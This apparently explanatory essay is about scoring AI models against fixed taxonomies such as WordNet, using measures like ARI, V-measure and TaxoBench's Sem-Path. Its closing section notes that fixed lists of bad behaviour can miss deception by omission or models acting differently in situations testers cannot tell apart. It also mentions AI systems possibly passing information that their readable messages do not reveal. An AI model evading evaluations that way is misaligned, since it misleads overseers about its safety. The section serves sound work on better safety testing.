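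When an answer is scored as wrong, the model may have mistaken a wolf for a husky, or it may have named one object in a picture of a desk, a keyboard and a mug when the picture was labeled with another. Some categories are also nearly impossible to tell apart. For example, WordNet has separate synsets for "sunglass", a lens that focuses sunlight, and "sunglasses", but ImageNet's pictures for the two are much the same.

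Free-text answers add another difficulty, because "dog" is a true answer for a picture labelled "golden retriever". In 2024, Simon Ging and colleagues used the hierarchy to ask a follow-up question, such as what type of dog it is. This can distinguish models that can't identify the breed from those that gave a general answer at first.

### A coherent grouping that scores below chance

Suppose a tester asks a model to sort six animals into groups and scores the result against WordNet.

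| | Groups |
|---|---|
| WordNet | dolphin, bat, horse (mammals); eagle, ostrich (birds); shark (fish) |
| Model | dolphin, shark (sea); bat, eagle (air); horse, ostrich (land) |

The ARI compares the two groupings pair by pair:

ARI = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs).

1. Six animals form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs.
2. WordNet puts four of these pairs together: dolphin–bat, dolphin–horse, bat–horse and eagle–ostrich.
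3. The model puts three pairs together: dolphin–shark, bat–eagle and horse–ostrich.
4. No pair is on both lists, so the number of shared pairs is 0.
5. If the model had grouped the animals at random, the expected number of shared pairs would be 4 × 3 / 15 = 0.8.
6. The formula takes the average of the two counts as the maximum: (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5.

The score is therefore

ARI = (0 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = −0.8 / 2.7 ≈ −0.30.

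The model's grouping by habitat is perfectly coherent, but it scores worse than the average random grouping because each of its groups contains one animal from each of two zoological classes.

There are 15 ways to divide six animals into three pairs, and six of them share no pair with WordNet. A model that paired the animals at random would therefore get the same −0.30 in 40% of cases. One of the six is dolphin with eagle, bat with ostrich, and horse with shark, which follows no obvious principle. Three pairs can score at most 0.44, for example by putting dolphin with bat, eagle with ostrich, and horse with shark. The tester would rank this above sorting by habitat, although horse and shark have little in common.

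### When a fixed ontology is the right key

The −0.30 is still the right score if the tester asked for WordNet's categories, and many users need those categories. A librarian who files books under an existing scheme gains nothing when a model proposes better categories, and a program that relies on WordNet's links will break if a model invents its own.

A fixed ontology also lets anyone look up the answer key and repeat the test, and lets developers compare this year's model with last year's. Most importantly, it prevents testers from changing the key after they see the results. With enough effort, people can find something in common between almost any two things, so if a developer could defend every miss by finding a principle that fits it, no model would ever fail.

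If a benchmark tests whether a model knows a taxonomy, any answer that differs from the key is an error, provided the key is correct. But such an answer is only a reason to investigate further if the benchmark tests *conceptual ability*, the ability to form and use sound categories, because the model may be using a sound category that the taxonomy lacks.

If a model takes instructions, the tester can often find out whether it doesn't know the expected categories or sorted by a different principle. The tester could ask the model to sort a set of animals by zoological class and then, in a separate request, by habitat, and score each answer against its own key. A model that does well on both has shown that it knows the classes and can also use another principle. This doesn't work for clusters or features taken from inside a model, because nobody chose the principle behind them in advance.

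### Partial credit for near misses

A common fix is to give partial credit for answers close to the right one in the hierarchy. Suppose a pair of animals from the same class earns one point and a pair from different classes earns half a point, because both animals are vertebrates. The habitat grouping then gets 1.5 points out of 3 instead of none. But an arbitrary grouping, such as dolphin with eagle, bat with ostrich, and horse with shark, also gets 1.5. Partial credit reduces the penalty for departing from WordNet whether or not there is a good reason to depart from it.

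Hierarchical scoring is more useful for errors within the taxonomy. Mistaking one breed of dog for another is a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a lorry, but a flat score counts them the same. Even so, ImageNet's organisers tried a hierarchical score in the contest's early years but dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler scores.

Partial credit for wording matters more. *LettRAGraph at LLMs4OL 2026 task flagship* (Lisena, Plu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system at the 2026 contest scored 0.36 with exact matching, 0.49 with fuzzy matching and 0.52 with matching by meaning. Much of what was counted wrong under exact matching apparently differed only in phrasing. The system did better with "closed-world constraints" in its prompt, which presumably told the model not to add anything of its own. It also kept only the links that two different prompts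 both produced. Both are sensible ways to avoid mistakes, but they would also tend to remove unusual concepts that were sound.

Looser matching can be too lenient. For OLLM, Lo and colleagues counted two names as similar if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.436, the median for synonyms in WordNet. Many words that are merely related could also exceed that threshold. A baseline that only copied links from the training data scored 0.837 on this measure, not far below OLLM's 0.915. One reason is that several links in one ontology could match the same link in the other. When Lo and colleagues allowed each link only one match and weighted matches by their similarity, OLLM scored 0.500 and the baseline 0.314.

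*TaxoBench* has a clearer warning. One of its scores, Sem-Path, takes each paper and compares the chain of headings above it in the expert's taxonomy with the chain in the model's. The cost *J* is the total dissimilarity of the matched headings, plus 1 for every level that one chain has and the other lacks. The paper's score is

1 / (1 + *J*).

If all the headings match but the model's chain is two levels short, *J* is 2 and the score is one third. The experts' taxonomies had 4.86 levels on average, while every model's average was below four, so the models lost most of their marks for missing levels, regardless of whether their headings matched. They scored between 28.1% and 30.0%, compared with 27.5% for a taxonomy that put every paper into a single category.

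Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues then removed the penalty for depth by collapsing each expert taxonomy to the depth of the model's. On ten surveys that people had also organised from scratch, people now scored 54% and models 39%. But when the researchers kept the expert's headings and assigned the papers to them at random, the result scored 77%. The measure therefore depends mainly on whether the headings resemble the expert's. A model that sorted the papers well under unfamiliar headings would score much lower than this random assignment.

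Telling models to build deeper taxonomies did not help. When told to use about five levels, GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth exactly, but two thirds of its lowest-level categories contained only one paper, and its ARI fell from 0.29 to 0.15. This is evidence against the idea that the models' shallower taxonomies were good and scored poorly only because of the depth penalty.

### More than one reference

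If the tester also had a list of animals grouped by habitat, the model's grouping would match it perfectly and get an ARI of 1. Scoring against several ontologies is the most direct way to handle concepts that one ontology leaves out.

Scoring against more keys gives a model more chances to match one by luck. For the six animals, the average ARI of the 15 possible sets of three pairs is 0 against either key alone. If the tester takes the better of the two scores for each set, the average rises to about 0.20. With dozens of ontologies, a random grouping would often score well against one of them. The tester should therefore choose the ontologies before seeing the results, then repeat the whole procedure with shuffled groups and report how far the model's score exceeds the shuffled score.

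Using multiple references also shows how much people disagree. Two annotators built their own taxonomies for ten of the *TaxoBench* surveys. Their ARI with each other was 0.23, while the models' agreement with the published experts was 0.36. People were well ahead of the models on Sem-Path, so these figures don't show that models organise papers better than people do. But if two competent people agree with each other less than that, a score of 0.36 cannot be far below what the test allows. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues accept that other taxonomies of the same papers may be valid and that not every difference from the expert is an error.

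Many benchmarks have only one reference and no human comparison. Having a second person do the task, even for a small sample, would show whether a model's agreement score of 0.35 is poor or about as high as the task permits.

### Expert review of the misses

Testers can also have people review answers that the key rejected. In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's validation images. They asked people which of several models' suggested labels fitted each image, and allowed more than one to be correct. The best models' answers matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

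Two years later, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every answer still marked wrong for a few of the best models and found that nearly half weren't mistakes. Many of the others were plainly wrong, so accepting every miss as an alternative reading of the picture would have hidden real failures.

Both studies kept ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so in the terms used for biology, they added missing facts but not missing categories. Reviewers could add "mug" to a picture labelled "desk", but they could not credit an answer outside the list. Beyer and colleagues were left with about 3,000 images that had no suitable label.

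Reviewing only the answers marked wrong also biases the result, because it can raise a score but never lower it. Some of the answers marked correct will be lucky or based on a faulty key, as with the species names in TaxoGlimpse. A fair review would take a random sample of both and hide from the reviewers which answers the key had accepted. It would also include some meaningless groupings, to measure how often reviewers see a pattern where there is none.

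Reviewers can recognise habitat at once, so they would accept the grouping of the six animals. They would help much less with unnamed concepts like those from AlphaZero, which grandmasters had to study before they could use them. Delayed scoring, the other remedy from biology, requires someone to record new facts in the meantime, and people rarely do this for everyday categories.

### Scores that need no reference

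Scoring without an answer key would be simpler, and Grandien and colleagues did this in June 2026 to detect absorption. Their scores are based on seven requirements for how a feature such as "tennis" should relate to a narrower one such as "tennis racket". Most of the scores below either use an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, or count which features are active together.

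| Requirement | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How alike the images that activate a feature are |
| Abstractness | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How alike the children of one parent are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong |
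| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent gets stronger as its strongest child does |

The fourth score, for example, is just a conditional probability:

*s* = *P*(parent active | child active).

If a model had a "sea animal" feature that was active on every picture of a dolphin or a shark, this score would be 1 for both children. A "mammal" feature above dolphin and bat could also score 1. The score doesn't depend on whether a grouping matches WordNet's, so the method suits a tester interested in concepts that WordNet doesn't list.

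The scoring method used by Grandien and colleagues still has a human standard built in, because its first requirement is that every node should correspond to a concept people can understand. They measure this by how similar a feature's images are, so a feature that nobody could describe might score well while failing the requirement the score is meant to represent. They also checked their structural scores against ImageNet's WordNet-based hierarchy. This is a reasonable check that the scores detect known hierarchies, but it gives no evidence that they can detect a sound hierarchy that people don't have.

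The encoder introduces its own biases into the score. In one autoencoder trained on CLIP, an encoder that learned from captioned pictures, a "pool" feature had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables beneath it. The pictures have little in common, but their captions share a word. Another feature grouped angels with birds, probably because of the wings. A score based on CLIP similarity may be high for both groups, while a person might accept only the angels and birds.

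An autoencoder can also meet some of the requirements without learning a meaningful hierarchy. H-SAE, one of the autoencoders in the comparison, has a built-in hierarchy, so it scored well by design on measures of whether parents and children are active together. But its children were rarely more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. Reporting only the scores for joint activity would have made a poor hierarchy look good.

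Asking a language model to judge quality is another way to avoid using an answer key, and it requires the same caution. In *TaxoBench*, GPT-4o judged that 76% of the models' taxonomies had sibling categories that overlapped in meaning. A similar automatic check found overlap in 81% of the experts' taxonomies, so the 76% figure alone doesn't show that the models did worse than experts.

### Trivial answers that score well

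Researchers have met this problem before in *word sense induction*, where a system groups many sentences containing the same word by meaning, without a list of meanings to choose from. The system may find a sense that the dictionary lacks. To allow for this, the organisers of a 2010 contest compared each system's groups with human-labelled senses using scores that don't require the groups to have matching names.

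One score was the V-measure. It combines *homogeneity* (*h*), which is 1 if no group mixes two senses, and *completeness* (*c*), which is 1 if no sense is split between groups:

V = 2*hc* / (*h* + *c*).

Suppose there are 100 sentences with "bank", half about rivers and half about money, and a system puts each sentence in its own group. No group mixes senses, so *h* = 1. Specifying one of 100 groups takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Knowing the sense reduces this to log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, so *c* = 1 − 5.64 / 6.64 = 0.15. The V-measure is then 0.26, even though the system has not grouped any sentences together.

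The contest's second score, the paired F-score, works like F1 on pairs of sentences and has the opposite weakness. A system that puts all 100 sentences in one group finds every pair that shares a sense, so its recall is 1. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,450 share a sense, so its precision is 0.49 and its F-score is 0.66.

The same thing happened in the real contest, where two groupings that contain no information about what the words mean each beat every system on one measure. Giving each sentence its own group would have scored 31.7% on V-measure, compared with 16.2% for the best system. Putting all the sentences in one group scored 63.5% on the paired F-score, slightly more than any system.

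The ARI gives both of these trivial answers exactly 0 because it subtracts the score expected by chance, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it also gave the habitat grouping −0.30. Correcting for chance does not give credit to a coherent grouping that the reference lacks.

Any new scoring rule should therefore be tested on deliberately bad answers before anyone uses it on a model. For the six animals, these would include a single group, six separate groups and random pairs. The test should also include a copy of the key under different names and a sound alternative, such as grouping by habitat. A rule that doesn't score the sound alternative above the random pairs is measuring agreement with the key. The five criteria for real concepts, such as stability and prediction on new data, could help distinguish sound alternatives from random groupings, but they take more work to apply than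 a formula.

### Safety tests with fixed lists

Developers' tests for dangerous model behavior also use a fixed list of categories. Pierucci and colleagues point out that evaluation and monitoring rely on categories people can specify, such as deception, manipulation, harmful intent and the pursuit of power.

Treating an incomplete list of bad behaviours as complete makes an AI system look safer than it is, because the system isn't penalised for behaviour missing from the list. If the list has ten kinds of bad behaviour and a model shows none of them, it passes, even if it shows an eleventh kind that nobody thought to include. This closed-world assumption has the opposite effect in tests of ability, where it makes protein models look worse than they are.

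The most likely gap is an ordinary behaviour that isn't on the list but that people could easily describe once they noticed it. ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins were a harmless example, since few testers would have thought to count them. A granularity mismatch, where a listed category is broader than its test, can also leave a gap. For example, a benchmark may list "deception" but test only for false statements, so a model that misleads people by omission would pass.

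Pierucci and colleagues are more concerned about distinctions for which people have no concept. A model might behave differently in two kinds of situation that look the same to its testers. If all the test cases were of one kind, the tests would miss how the model behaves in the other. They suggest, but have not shown, that such distinctions could also spread among AI systems that work together, and that the systems' readable messages would reveal only part of what they exchange.

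This danger is limited, because harmful acts matter for their effects on people, and people can usually recognise those effects even if they can't describe why the model acted. A test can check whether an agent deleted files, moved money or copied data without permission, even if nobody understands the concept that led it to do so. But such a test can miss harms that appear long after it ends, and it can't catch a model that acts badly only in certain situations unless one of them arises during the test.

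Fixed lists, like fixed ontologies, are worth keeping because they let outsiders compare models and prevent developers from quietly redefining a failure afterwards. Testers could add an open-ended search, in which people read a random sample of the transcripts that raised no alarm and group anything odd they find. Researchers could likewise examine and group the stable, influential features inside the model that nobody can explain. An unexplained feature would not prove that the model is dangerous, and most would probably turn out to be mundane. But safety reports could include the number that remain unexplained, so that readers don't mistake "no listed behaviour found" for "no dangerous behaviour".
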